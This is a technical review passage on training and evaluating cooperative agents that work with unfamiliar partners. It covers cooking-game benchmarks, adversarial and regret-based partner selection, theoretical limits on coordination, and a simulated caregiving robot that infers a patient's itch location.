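Researchers usually test such agents with simulated partners that were absent from training. Two papers from May 2026 show why this can be a weak test. Both describe agents with two levels of control: one part of the network chooses among five or six *skills*, and another chooses each move until the skill ends. Without further incentives, the skills tend to become the same. In the paper on action disentanglement, Ahmad and colleagues add a reward for moves that differ between skills. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) instead reward a skill for leading to situations that are similar across partners but different from those the other skills produce.

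In both papers, the agent practises with 16 self-play partners. An extra reward encourages these partners to differ in style, and saved checkpoints provide different levels of ability. The researchers repeat the procedure to create 16 more partners for the test. With these new partners, the two agents scored 60 and 57 points in Counter Circuit, compared with 51 for a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had practised with the same population. In Cramped Room they scored 173 and 166, compared with 138.

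These results show that the agents did more than memorise their 16 practice partners, but not how they would handle behaviour that the procedure never produces. In the notation of the first section, the procedure defines a distribution D over partner policies, and both the 16 practice partners and the 16 test partners are drawn from D. If D gives no probability to cooks who only serve, no such cook will appear in either group, however many partners are drawn.

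Pairing agents from separate runs of the same method is common and has the same limitation. It can also be an easy test, because both agents have learned to adapt to strangers, and a person or a simpler program may not adapt.

Teiletche and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. They wrote four test partners by hand, without a language model, and did not give PopGen the descriptions. Each partner does only part of the job. The experiment's kitchen is larger than the original ones and rewards every completed subtask, so its scores can't be compared with those in other papers. The table gives averages over five training runs. The "self-play" agent practised with four fully trained self-play partners, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent with three checkpoints from each of four runs.

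| Partner | PopGen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads onions and starts the pot, but never serves | 341 | 242 | 150 | 81 |
| Loads onions, but never starts the pot or serves | 36 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Fetches a plate and serves, but never loads onions | 53 | 0 | 0 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup and serves it, but never loads onions | 53 | 0 | 0 | 112 |
| Average of these four | 121 | 63 | 41 | 86 |
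| Average with the agent's own practice partners | 212 | 134 | 157 | 313 |

The self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents earned nothing with either of the partners who only serve. Teiletche and colleagues examined 20 self-play practice partners and found that about 80% of the subtasks these partners carried out were fetching onions or putting them in the pot, and that they served practically no soup. The agents had always had someone to load the pot for them, so with a partner who was waiting for soup, they did not load it themselves, and both cooks waited. More partners produced by the same procedure would probably have been onion carriers too, so testing with them would have missed the problem.

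This is not a fair test of Fictitious Co-Play at full scale, because Strouse and colleagues used 96 partners instead of 12, and many of theirs could complete the whole task. The fall to zero recurred in only one of the three other games Teiletche and colleagues tried. In that game, two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks, and a population of four self-play partners covered only 2.8 of the landmarks on average. In one case, all four partners had settled on the same landmark. In a foraging game, the worst-partner scores were close, at 0.76 for PopGen and 0.73 for Fictitious Co-Play.

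PopGen's agent also has clear weaknesses. The CoMeDi agent scored more than twice as much as PopGen's with both partners who only serve, and loaded roughly 2 to 2.5 times as many onions for them. When the partner loaded onions but never started the pot, PopGen's agent started it less than once per game and served 0.7 soups on average, compared with 8.1 when the partner started the pot. Its score with its worst partner averaged 31 over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 45, so some runs must have done far worse than that. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that results may vary between runs because language models write both the descriptions and the programs, and that they have not tested the method with people.

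A few well-chosen partners made a large difference, though. Every PopGen agent trained with only one or two distinct programs scored about zero with at least one of the handwritten partners. With three or more programs, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. The benefit of adding programs levelled off after four.

Other papers partly test agents with new kinds of partner. *State Blocking* pairs its agents with partners from five other training methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA, and reports that its agents got the highest average score. This is a broader test than pairing agents from the same method, but all these partners learned from the reward for soup. The paper's scores for agents from separate runs are also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each kitchen's penalty settings by comparing such scores.

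Zhang and colleagues change the kitchen and the partner at once. In their meeting game, CEC earned about half as much as CECP when the setting and partner were both new, while self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed whenever the goals moved. CECP never trained in the five original cooking kitchens, but its agents scored higher there on average than agents other methods had trained for each kitchen. In 100 further generated kitchens, the agents trained for a single kitchen failed, as one would expect. The test covers new settings very well, but the new partners still came from the same method as the agent.

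### Imitations of recorded players

A human proxy reproduces hesitations and routes that an agent may never have met if it practised only with self-taught cooks. GAMMA raised scores with human proxies for all three simulated populations that Liang and colleagues tried, most clearly in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, which allow the most ways of dividing the work. They excluded agents that had practised with human clones from this comparison, because such agents can do well with another clone without being equally good with people.

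CECP and State Blocking also did best with proxies in their own papers. In the papers by Ahmad and colleagues, the agents with skills scored about 44 with the proxy in Counter Circuit, compared with 38 for Fictitious Co-Play. The methods ranked in the same order as with the simulated partners, but all of them scored lower.

Several such results provide little independent confirmation, because most of the proxies imitate the same recordings, which Carroll and colleagues published in 2019. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their test proxy on five games per kitchen, and on only three for Forced Coordination, so the test omits any habit that doesn't appear in those games. The proxy also can't adapt to the agent during a game, as people do.

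### Games with people

The table summarises the experiments with real people, whose behaviour does not come from any training procedure. In each experiment, the team that developed the method also ran the comparison.

| Study | Participants | Kitchens and games | Scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter; nine agents, one minute per game | Human-adaptive GAMMA scored 60% and 43% more than the best earlier method in the two kitchens | Mostly followed the scores |
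| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 40 | All five original kitchens; seven agents, one minute per game | State Blocking scored highest in all five | Highest for smooth coordination |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring; six agents, 200 steps per game | CECP scored significantly more than each of the others | More adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way |
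| Ahmad and colleagues, action disentanglement | 24 | All five original kitchens; two agents | Higher than the one comparison agent in all five | None reported |
| Ahmad and colleagues, partner-aware skills | 19 | All five original kitchens; two agents | Higher than the one comparison agent in all five | None reported |

The clearest test of GAMMA's central idea compares practice with a simulated population to practice with a model of that population. In Multi-strategy Counter, an agent scored 64 with people after practising directly with partners from Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP), a method that rewards partners for acting differently from one another. An agent that practised with GAMMA's model of these partners scored 88. Modelling only human recordings was less reliable, and improved on practice with a simple clone in just one of the two kitchens. The simple clone was a better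 training partner than Strouse and colleagues' results would suggest, and produced the best of the older agents in the more complicated kitchen.

One participant started leaving onions on the counter and commented that the GAMMA agent then did the same. Others found the plain Fictitious Co-Play agent illogical or inconsistent. Liang and colleagues suspect that this happened when people behaved in ways the agent had not met in training, although the comments alone cannot establish that. Ratings did not always match scores. People rated the CoMeDi agent highly in Counter Circuit, even though it did badly in the other kitchen.

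The State Blocking experiment does not reproduce GAMMA's advantage. In games with people across the five kitchens, State Blocking averaged 2.9 deliveries, and a method that mixes random actions into the partner's play averaged 2.6. MEP averaged 2.1, while Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA both averaged 1.4. The kitchens and training set-up differed from those in Liang and colleagues' study, so both results may be right, but the ranking of the methods evidently depends on how researchers implement and test them. The State Blocking agent also had the fewest collisions per delivery, which is useful evidence because a skilled person can raise the score by working around a clumsy agent.

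Zhang and colleagues examined the CECP network's internal workings during the games with people. The network predicted participants' next movements better than chance, and did so more accurately for people who scored well. This could mean that weak or erratic players are harder for the agent to predict, or simply that games go better when the agent and the participant happen to anticipate each other well. The researchers also applied a classifier that had been trained to read simulated partners' skill from the network. The participants it classed as most skilled reported, on average, the most experience with the game.

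The human tests by Ahmad and colleagues partly make up for their narrow choice of simulated partners, because the participants had not learned to cook from the same reward and procedure. However, to keep the sessions short, the researchers compared each agent only with Hierarchical Population Training, an earlier method with skills. That method had done worse than Fictitious Co-Play in four of the five kitchens with simulated partners and in all five with the human proxy, so beating it with people does not show that the new agents would beat Fictitious Co-Play. In each study, the researchers also excluded six people who had not finished both sessions. If some of them quit because an agent was hard to work with, the averages leave out people for whom the method did badly.

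The two papers should not count as separate human experiments either. They report different methods and different numbers of participants, but their average scores are the same after rounding for both agents in all five kitchens. In Counter Circuit, for instance, both report 40 points for the earlier method and about 63 for the new one. Both report an improvement of 22% to 47%, but the scores they list give improvements of about 30% to 75%.

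## Preparing for the least favourable partner in a known set

A high average score can hide partners with whom the agent fails completely, such as the cooks in Teiletche and colleagues' experiment who only serve. If the designers have a finite list of training partners, they can look for such failures after training, but they can also have the agent practise more often with the partners it handles badly. Fictitious Co-Play draws its 96 partners equally often, though there is no particular reason to weight them equally when the agent will meet strangers. Villin and colleagues treat the choice of weights as a problem in game theory. They also derive a guarantee for partners who are not on the list, but it is very weak.

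### A game over the weights

Let β(h) be the share of practice games that the agent plays with partner h, and U(π, β) its average score under these weights. Villin and colleagues imagine a game between the designers, who choose the policy π to make this score high, and an opponent, who chooses the weights β to make it low:

max_π min_β U(π, β).

The opponent can always put all the weight on the partner with whom the agent does worst, so the inner minimum is the worst-case utility of π. A policy that solves this maximin game therefore has the highest worst-case utility over the list of partners. In the regret version, the opponent chooses weights to make the average regret high, and the designers try to keep it low. In both versions, the list includes a copy of the agent.

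With a finite list of partners, finitely many states and actions, and a fixed number of steps, the game has a *value*, an expected score that the designers can guarantee and the opponent can stop them from exceeding, whichever side commits first. To prove this, we can treat a policy that acts at random as a random draw of one deterministic policy before play begins. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the game becomes a table with a row for each of them and a column for each partner. The expected score is linear in the row probabilities and linear in the column probabilities, so the classical minimax theorem applies.

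The cup example from the first section illustrates this. If the robot has to fix its release time in advance, it can keep its error to at most 1 second by releasing at 2 seconds. If the opponent has to commit first, it can put half the weight on people who need 1 second and half on people who need 3. Every release time between 1 and 3 seconds then has an average error of 1 second, so the value is 1 whichever side commits first. Releasing at 1 second is also a best response to these weights, but its worst error is 2 seconds, so finding the worst weights and then training a best response to them does not guarantee the smallest worst-case error.

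Villin and colleagues look for the policy and the weights together, with a method called gradient descent-ascent:

1. Start with a random policy and equal weights.
2. Estimate the agent's score with each partner.
3. Reduce each partner's weight in proportion to the agent's score with that partner, then correct the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Improve the policy a little on the weighted average, and go back to step 2.

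Suppose the agent scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with three partners, and the step size is 0.4. The weights start at 0.33 each and fall by 0.08, 0.20 and 0.32. The correction then adds 0.2 to each, giving about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.21. The agent now plays more than twice as often with its worst partner as with its best. For the regret game, step 3 instead raises each weight in proportion to the regret.

Earlier theory guarantees that this procedure converges for simple policies and fixed partners. A copy of the agent changes as the agent learns, so the researchers used a slightly older version of the agent as the copy.

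### Partners with whom nobody can succeed

In the maximin game, the agent may learn nothing if every policy scores zero with one of the possible partners. One example is a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone and the partner never moves. The opponent can choose this partner every time, so the agent practises only games in which its actions make no difference. An opponent that maximises regret has no reason to choose this partner, because every policy has zero regret with them, as with the severe tremor in the first section.

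Regret takes more computation than maximin, however, because the designers need the best achievable score with every partner. In their cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues estimated these scores by training a separate agent for each scenario. For the maximin game, they assume that some policies do better than others with each partner on the list. This excludes the motionless cook but few other partners. A partner with whom the best agent delivers one soup and all others deliver none would still meet the assumption, and could take up most of the practice.

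Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues observed the problem in practice in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025). Their method, GOAT, replaces the list with a learned model of partners like the one in GAMMA. A small opponent network chooses a latent embedding, and the model plays the corresponding partner. The model stays frozen, so the opponent can only choose partners that resemble the cooperative play in the model's training data. When the researchers rewarded the opponent for low scores, it mostly stayed in one region of the embeddings, which included a partner who stood still in a corner. When they rewarded it for regret, it moved to a new region whenever the agent had learned to handle the old one, and the agent's final score was higher.

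The researchers also tested GOAT with 40 people. It scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, its score was not significantly different from GAMMA's, and the researchers think both agents were close to the best possible score there.

GOAT estimates the best achievable score by pairing the simulated partner with a copy of itself. This saves a lot of computation, but it probably underestimates the score achievable with specialists. Two copies of a cook who only serves deliver nothing, so the estimated regret is never above zero, even though an agent that loaded the pot would do well with this cook. The opponent would therefore not be rewarded for choosing the kind of partner that Teiletche and colleagues' baseline agents failed to work with.

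### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tried their methods on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which is small enough to solve exactly. In each round, if both players cooperate, each gets 4 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The players have separate payoffs, so a partner can do well at the agent's expense.

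The nine training partners include one who always cooperates, one who always defects, some who copy the agent's last move, some who do the opposite, and one who plays at random. For the test, the researchers generated 512 new partners by varying these nine slightly.

| How the agent trained | Average, training partners | Worst case | Worst regret | Average, new partners | Worst case | Worst regret |
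|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| No training, random moves | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, each method was best at what it had trained for. Self-play did worse than random moves on every measure.

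The maximin policy nearly always defects. Its least favourable partner always defects, and nobody can earn more than 1 point a round with that partner. Once the opponent had moved the weight to this partner, the agent no longer met anyone who cooperated, so it never learned a sensible response to cooperation. This failure is subtler than the one with the motionless cook, because the agent could still learn from the defector, but only how to respond to defection. The worst regret, 9.00, occurs when the agent meets a copy of itself. Each copy earns 3 points, whereas two cooperators would each earn 12.

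When the agent's own copy is on the list, no other policy can have the same worst-case utility and a lower worst-case regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could. To earn the full 3 points from a constant defector, a policy has to defect in every round until the partner cooperates, so two copies of it will never begin to cooperate. Designers who want the agent to cooperate with its own copy have to accept a somewhat lower score with the defector. The minimax regret policy makes roughly this trade, giving up 0.74 points in the worst case and reducing the worst regret from 9.00 to 3.79.

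The new partners were in some ways easier than the old ones. The researchers let each action probability shift by at most a quarter, so a constant defector could start cooperating occasionally but could not become more hostile. The worst-case scores of the regret and equal-weights policies rose.

### Cooking with new partners

The larger experiment used a version of the cooking game in which the cooks make tomato soup and see only the part of the kitchen around them. A soup is again worth 20 points. The researchers trained ten partners in small groups, giving each its own preferences, such as how much it valued rewards that went to the other cook. They repeated this with new random numbers to create ten test partners. More test scenarios came from Melting Pot, a published benchmark for this kind of problem. The table gives average points in two kitchens, over three training runs.

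| How the agent trained | Average, training partners | Worst case | Average, new partners | Worst case | Worst case, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 224.9 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 148.7 |
| Equal weights | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 106.3 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 29.0 |

Choosing the weights clearly helped. With the least favourable new partner, the maximin agent scored about three soups' worth of points, roughly twice as many as the agent trained with equal weights. But its worst-case score fell 71% from about eleven soups with the training partners, while the equal-weights agent's fell 65%. The maximin and regret agents had worst-case scores of 66.0 and 65.1 with the new partners, a difference well within the variation between runs, so neither was clearly better.

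Part of the fall may be due to the partners themselves, since even a random policy averaged 42.8 points with the training partners and only 32.2 with the new ones. Still, the same procedure produced both groups, so in the terms of the previous section the new partners were new individuals and not a new kind of partner. Even for these, a list of ten was too short to protect the worst case. The results with Melting Pot were much better, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the new partners. All the partners in these tests were simulated.

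The maximin agent also had the highest average score with the training partners, which is odd because equal weighting optimises that average. With unlimited training, the equal-weights agent should have scored highest on it. Its learning curves show that in one kitchen it was still scoring close to zero with at least one partner when training ended. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights work like a curriculum and speed up learning. Some of the maximin agent's advantage may therefore come from learning faster within the 40 million training steps, and longer training might reduce it. The regret agent may have scored lower because its estimates of the best achievable scores were rough.

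### How far the guarantee reaches

Real partners will not be on the list, so Villin and colleagues also calculate how much the agent can lose with somebody who merely resembles a training partner. They define the distance between two partners as the largest difference in their action probabilities in any state:

d(h, h′) = max_s Σ_b | h(s, b) − h′(s, b) |.

Identical partners are at distance 0. Two partners are at distance 2, the maximum, if there is some state in which they never choose the same action. Now suppose that the training set is an *ε-net*, meaning that every real partner lies within distance ε of some training partner.

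Take a game of T steps, and let ‖ρ‖∞ be the largest reward possible in one step. If a real partner replaces the similar training partner, two things change at each step. The expected reward for the step changes by at most ε‖ρ‖∞. The probabilities of the next states also change, by at most ε in total, and ending up in a bad state can cost at most all the reward still to come. A step with k more steps after it therefore contributes at most ε‖ρ‖∞(1 + k) to the difference. Adding these contributions gives a total that grows with the square of the game's length. Villin and colleagues state the result as

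| U(π, h) − U(π, h′) | < εT²‖ρ‖∞ / 2.

The proof contains a small error, and its steps add up to εT(T + 1)‖ρ‖∞/2. If rewards are never negative, as in both experiments, a more careful calculation gives half of that, because a distance of ε means that only ε/2 of the probability has moved. The published formula therefore still holds in these games.

The agent's worst score in training limits how badly it can do with a real partner. The real partner with whom it does worst has a neighbour on the training list. The agent's score with that neighbour is at least its worst score in training, and its score with the real partner is less than εT²‖ρ‖∞/2 below its score with the neighbour. For regret the margin is twice as large, because the best achievable score can also shift. The average score has no such guarantee, because all the real partners might resemble the training partner with whom the agent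 does worst.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and the largest reward was 5, so the allowance is 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points. The maximin policy's worst-case score in training was 3.00. Subtracting the allowance gives a guaranteed score of −8.25, which is uninformative because scores in this game can't fall below zero. The more careful count gives an allowance of 7.5, which still puts the guarantee below zero, at −4.5.

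The measured worst case stayed at 3.00 with the new partners, but this doesn't test the formula, because the lowest score came from the game with the agent's own copy, which doesn't depend on the other test partners. The payoffs also give this policy a guarantee that doesn't require an ε-net. If it defects until the partner cooperates, it earns 1 point in every round before that and 5 points in the round when it happens, so it gets at least 3 points with any partner.

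The allowance becomes very large in longer games. In a cooking game of 400 steps, where the largest reward is 20 for a delivery, keeping the possible loss below one delivery requires ε × 400² × 20 / 2 < 20, so ε must be below 0.0000125. Every real cook would have to match some training partner's action probabilities almost perfectly in every state. The formula is far too pessimistic here because it allows for a delivery at every step, but a better estimate of the rewards would not remove the main difficulty.

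That difficulty arises because the formula measures distance by the state in which two partners differ most, however rarely that state occurs. If a person plays exactly like a training partner but always waits in one state where the partner always fetches an onion, the distance between them is 2, the maximum. If a partner has two possible actions in each of ten states, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic partners, all at distance 2 from one another. With ε at 0.5, no training partner can be close to two of them, so the list needs at least 1,024 entries. With 100 states, it needs about 10³⁰.

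### Generating difficult but competent partners

Designers can also create new partners during training to expose the agent's current weaknesses, instead of using a fixed list. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) does this in rounds. Each round trains a new partner to maximise the current agent's regret, together with a best response to that partner, and adds the partner to a collection. The agent then practises with partners drawn from the whole collection with equal probability, so that it does not forget earlier ones.

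Maximising regret isn't enough to produce useful partners. Wang and colleagues give a simple example where the partner chooses between X and Y. If it chooses X, the pair earns 5 points whatever the agent does, so there is nothing to regret. If it chooses Y, the pair earns 1 point or 0, depending on what the agent does. A partner trained to maximise regret will choose Y, although the pair then earns less.

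One remedy is to reward the partner for regret plus λ times its score with its best response. Let R_max be the highest score that any partner could reach with its best response, and R_min the lowest that any partner could reach with the current agent. Wang and colleagues prove that a partner trained to the optimum will then score at least

(λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

with its best response. If R_max is 100 and R_min is 0, a λ of 4 guarantees 80 points.

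This still allows a partner that cooperates perfectly with its best response but ruins the game as soon as the agent does something the best response would never do. Wang and colleagues describe a robot cook in a narrow corridor that stops for the rest of the game if anybody comes too close. The best response keeps its distance, so the pair scores well and the robot counts as competent. An agent that comes too close even once can do nothing more and learns little from the rest of the game.

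ROTATE therefore also measures competence partway through the game. Let Reg(s) be the agent's regret if play continues from state s, and V(s) the score that the partner and its best response could still achieve from there. The partner learns to maximise

2 · E_mix[ Reg(s) ] + λ₁ · E_agent[ V(s) ] + λ₂ · E_best[ V(s) ].

Here E_agent averages over the states the partner reaches with the agent, E_best over the states the partner reaches with its best response, and E_mix over both equally. The robot cook would lose reward through the λ₁ term, because nobody could achieve anything from the states reached after it had stopped.

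*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and Carroll, 2025) addresses such self-sabotage differently, by requiring every partner to stay rational, meaning that its policy must be optimal with at least one possible partner. Wang and colleagues point out that rationality doesn't imply competence, or competence rationality. A policy can be optimal with one partner and still commit sabotage in situations that never arise with that partner, and a competent policy need not be optimal with any partner.

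Wang and colleagues tested the loophole in a five-step game where either player can end play at a loss. Partners trained on regret measured from the start of the game almost always ended play in more than a third of the possible states, while ROTATE's partners almost never did.

They then compared ROTATE with six other methods in a foraging game and the five original kitchens. In each, the agents played with 9 to 13 new partners, some trained by self-play, some trained by a method that rewards incompatible habits, and some written by hand. The table includes an agent trained with partners that only tried to minimise the score. The worst-case columns give each agent's score with its least favourable partner, as a percentage of the best score the researchers could find with that partner.

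| Task | ROTATE, average | Score-minimising partners, average | Fictitious Co-Play, average | ROTATE, worst case | Score-minimising partners, worst case | Fictitious Co-Play, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of food collected) | 89.5 | 19.0 | 77.9 | 79% | 15% | 62% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 129.0 | 34% | 28% | 25% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 181.6 | 56% | 64% | 40% |
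| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 42% | 26% | 22% |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 83.1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 72.1 | 39% | 31% | 30% |

ROTATE had the highest average and worst-case scores of the seven methods in five of the six tasks. The agent trained with score-minimising partners did best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. It did very badly in the foraging game and in Forced Coordination, where the players need each other. This is strong evidence that training with hostile partners prepares an agent poorly for cooperation.

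In three kitchens, however, ROTATE still achieved less than 45% of the best known score with its least favourable partner. Its lead over the next-best method was sometimes tiny, such as 39% against 38% in Counter Circuit. With human proxies, it had the highest average in two kitchens and roughly matched the best methods in the others. Wang and colleagues did not test it with people.

The protection against sabotage also matters less in these tasks than in the specially designed game. When the researchers measured regret and competence only from the start, the agent did nearly as well in several tasks. The theorems concern the partners' competence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that training with such partners makes the agent better. In practice, not all the partners were competent, since 2 of the 30 in the foraging game did nothing.

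### Two limits in theory

The arbitrarily large regret of non-adaptive policies, mentioned in the first section, is one failure that does not depend on how well the designers choose the training partners. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) state this result in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* for policies that respond only to the current state and ignore what the partner did earlier. Suppose that one user wants tea every morning and another wants coffee, and the robot cannot remember which user it is serving. If it chooses at random, it will be wrong on about 500 of 1,000 mornings, and no other fixed rule has a better worst case. A robot that remembers what the user reached for on the first morning makes at most one mistake.

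Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a helper that collects two kinds of fruit for a simulated user, who may like or dislike either kind. The fixed policy with the best worst case avoids both kinds, so it never brings the user anything unpleasant, but it is no help to a user who likes fruit. They also tested helpers that inferred the user's tastes from their movements. These did much better in the worst case across 441 combinations of tastes. The helper sometimes misjudged the user's tastes because different tastes led to the same movements, but these mistakes usually did little harm. The simulated users ignored the helper, which made their tastes easier to infer than those of people who react to it.

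*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) proves that even an agent that adapts is not guaranteed to cooperate with every group of people who are sensible and get on well with each other. The paper studies repeated games in which each player has private preferences. A player is "sensible" if they eventually do nearly as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. A group "gets on well" if any two members do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

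The counterexample is a group with a secret handshake. In the first k rounds, members use an agreed code of moves to tell each other their preferences, then settle on a good outcome. If a partner gets the code wrong, a member switches to a cautious learning rule that protects its own interests. Each member is sensible, and any two members do well together. A newcomer with N possible moves has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing the right sequence. With four moves and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024. A newcomer who fails doesn't learn what the partner wants, and in the worst case the partner earns nothing for the whole game.

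Observing the group helps. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose that the agent should study recorded games, imitate a member for the first few rounds, and then commit to a fixed way of playing. They choose it so that a sensible partner who responds to it can expect to do about as well as in the opening rounds. The agent therefore needs far less data than it would to imitate the whole game. With two moves per player, one factor in their formula for the number of recordings is 2¹² = 4,096 for five rounds of imitation, and 2²⁰², or about 6 × 10⁶⁰, for a hundred rounds. The recordings have to include each player's preferences as well as their moves, so the designers would need to know what the people wanted.

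## A caregiving robot and patients who move unexpectedly

A caregiving robot may have to help a patient without being told the patient's goal. A patient with an itch knows where it is, but the robot has to infer the location from the patient's movements while its arm is close to the patient's body. Two studies by overlapping teams examined this problem in simulation in 2022 and 2023. One trained a robot to recognise what new patients needed, and the other searched for patients who would make such robots fail. Researchers have since built much more realistic simulated patients but have hardly begun to test the resulting robots with real patients.

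### An itch that only the patient can locate

Both studies used Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for caregiving robots. A simulated patient sits in a wheelchair fitted with a robot arm, and the simulator places an itch somewhere on the patient's arm. In the version that He and colleagues used in 2022, the patient can move ten joints in the right arm and upper chest but needs the robot to scratch the itch. The robot receives its own joint angles, the positions of the patient's joints and the contact forces, but not the location of the itch. An encounter lasts 100 time steps. A patient who turns the itchy side of the arm towards the robot makes the itch easier to reach and gives the robot a clue to its location.

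He and colleagues had no recordings of real patients, so they created simulated ones by training a patient and a robot together with PPO, giving both the location of the itch. The two shared a reward for scratching, which led the patient to learn movements that helped the robot. The researchers then kept the patient and trained a new robot to work with it, without giving the new robot the location.

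They varied the patients in two ways. They put the itch in different places, and they made movement more or less costly. If b is the patient's action, the pair learned to maximise

E[ Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, b_t) − c · ‖b_t‖² ],

where c is an effort penalty of 3, 3.5 or 4. Patients with a higher penalty move less and more steadily. In a demonstration with penalties from 0 to 60, those with high penalties were more likely to hold the itch out for the robot than to try to scratch it themselves.

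The behavioural bound therefore includes only patients who want to be scratched and have learned to make that easy for a robot. The procedure does not produce patients who flinch, have spasms or fall asleep. He and colleagues call the population a first step. They wanted a robot that could cope when the population turned out to be incomplete.

### Recognising a patient from recent movements

Their method is called Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding, or PALM. It works as follows:

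1. At each time step, an encoder network reads the last four steps of the encounter, including the patient's movements, and condenses them into a latent embedding z of four numbers.
2. A decoder network uses z to predict the patient's next movement.
3. The robot's policy receives z together with the current observation and chooses the robot's next movement.
4. With a new patient, the robot first works for 25 encounters, about two and a half minutes by the researchers' count. The encoder and decoder then go through one to five small updates that improve their predictions for this patient. The policy itself does not change.

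The encoder and decoder learn to minimise

‖ decoder(z) − b_next ‖² + c_KL · KL( q(z | recent steps), N(0, I) ).

The first term is the error in predicting the patient's next movement, b_next. The second is a penalty, also used in GAMMA, that keeps the embeddings of similar patients close together. GAMMA uses such a pair of networks to generate practice partners, whereas PALM uses its pair to recognise a partner during the encounter.

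A robot that predicts a patient's movements can check its predictions by tracking the patient with a camera, even though a real patient gives it no reward signal. Two earlier methods, LILI and RILI, learn their embeddings by predicting rewards, so a robot can't use camera tracking to update them.

He and colleagues used a simpler task to examine what the embedding captures. The robot has to move a person to a hidden target on a circle, and its only clue to the target's direction is that the person pushes at right angles to it once the robot makes contact. They trained PALM with targets on three quarters of the circle, and the embeddings formed a ring with a gap. The embeddings of people with targets in the last quarter fell partly in the gap, where they belong, and the test-time updates filled in more of it. No ring appeared when the researchers instead trained a network to reproduce labels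 they had assigned to the people.

PALM trained the new robot mostly by imitation, with a small part left to trial and error. At every practice step, the researchers looked up what the original robot, which knew where the itch was, would have done, and trained the new robot to do the same. The imitation term had ten times the weight of the trial-and-error (PPO) term, and they found it essential for scratching. The method therefore needs an expert robot for every practice patient, which is easy to provide in simulation but very hard to provide for real people.

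The four-step window is another limitation. If a patient pulls away early in the encounter and then holds still, that movement soon drops out of the window. After that, the robot can use it only if its effects still show in the patient's posture or the robot's own position.

### Scores on the untrained part of the arm

To test PALM outside its training distribution, He and colleagues divided the arm surface into four equal parts. The practice patients had itches in three of them, and the test patients had itches in the fourth. The researchers repeated this with three increasingly varied populations. The table compares PALM with a network that also has a memory but learns no explicit embedding, much like the one Strouse and colleagues used in the cooking game. A robot that knows the hidden information would score 1.

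| Patients | PALM, trained parts of the arm | PALM, new part | Memory network, trained parts | Memory network, new part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, three effort penalties | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the simplest population, the memory network did slightly better than PALM with familiar itch locations but only about half as well with new ones. Someone who tested both only on the trained parts of the arm would have wrongly chosen the memory network. PALM also lost about a third of its score on the new part of the arm, so it reduced the problem without solving it.

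The scores also fall from row to row, even on the trained parts of the arm. Adding more itch locations and effort levels lowered PALM's score from 0.75 to 0.34. The broader population covers more patients, but the robot serves each of them less well, at least with the same small networks.

The test-time updates raised the scores on the new part of the arm only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51, from 0.49 to 0.50 and from 0.26 to 0.29. (The last starting value is 0.25 in the researchers' other table.) In the first case the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.08, so the improvement could easily be chance. In the simplest version of the scratching task, PALM scored 0.50 without the prediction term and 0.48 with it, although the researchers write that predicting movements helped in every version. The clearest benefit came from training the encoder together with the policy. When the researchers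 trained the encoder first and then froze it, the scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.21.

They also tried a washing task, in which the robot has to find and clean a ten-centimetre patch on the forearm. PALM again did best with patches in new places, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suggest that a robot can succeed just by keeping its tool on the forearm while the patient turns the arm to help.

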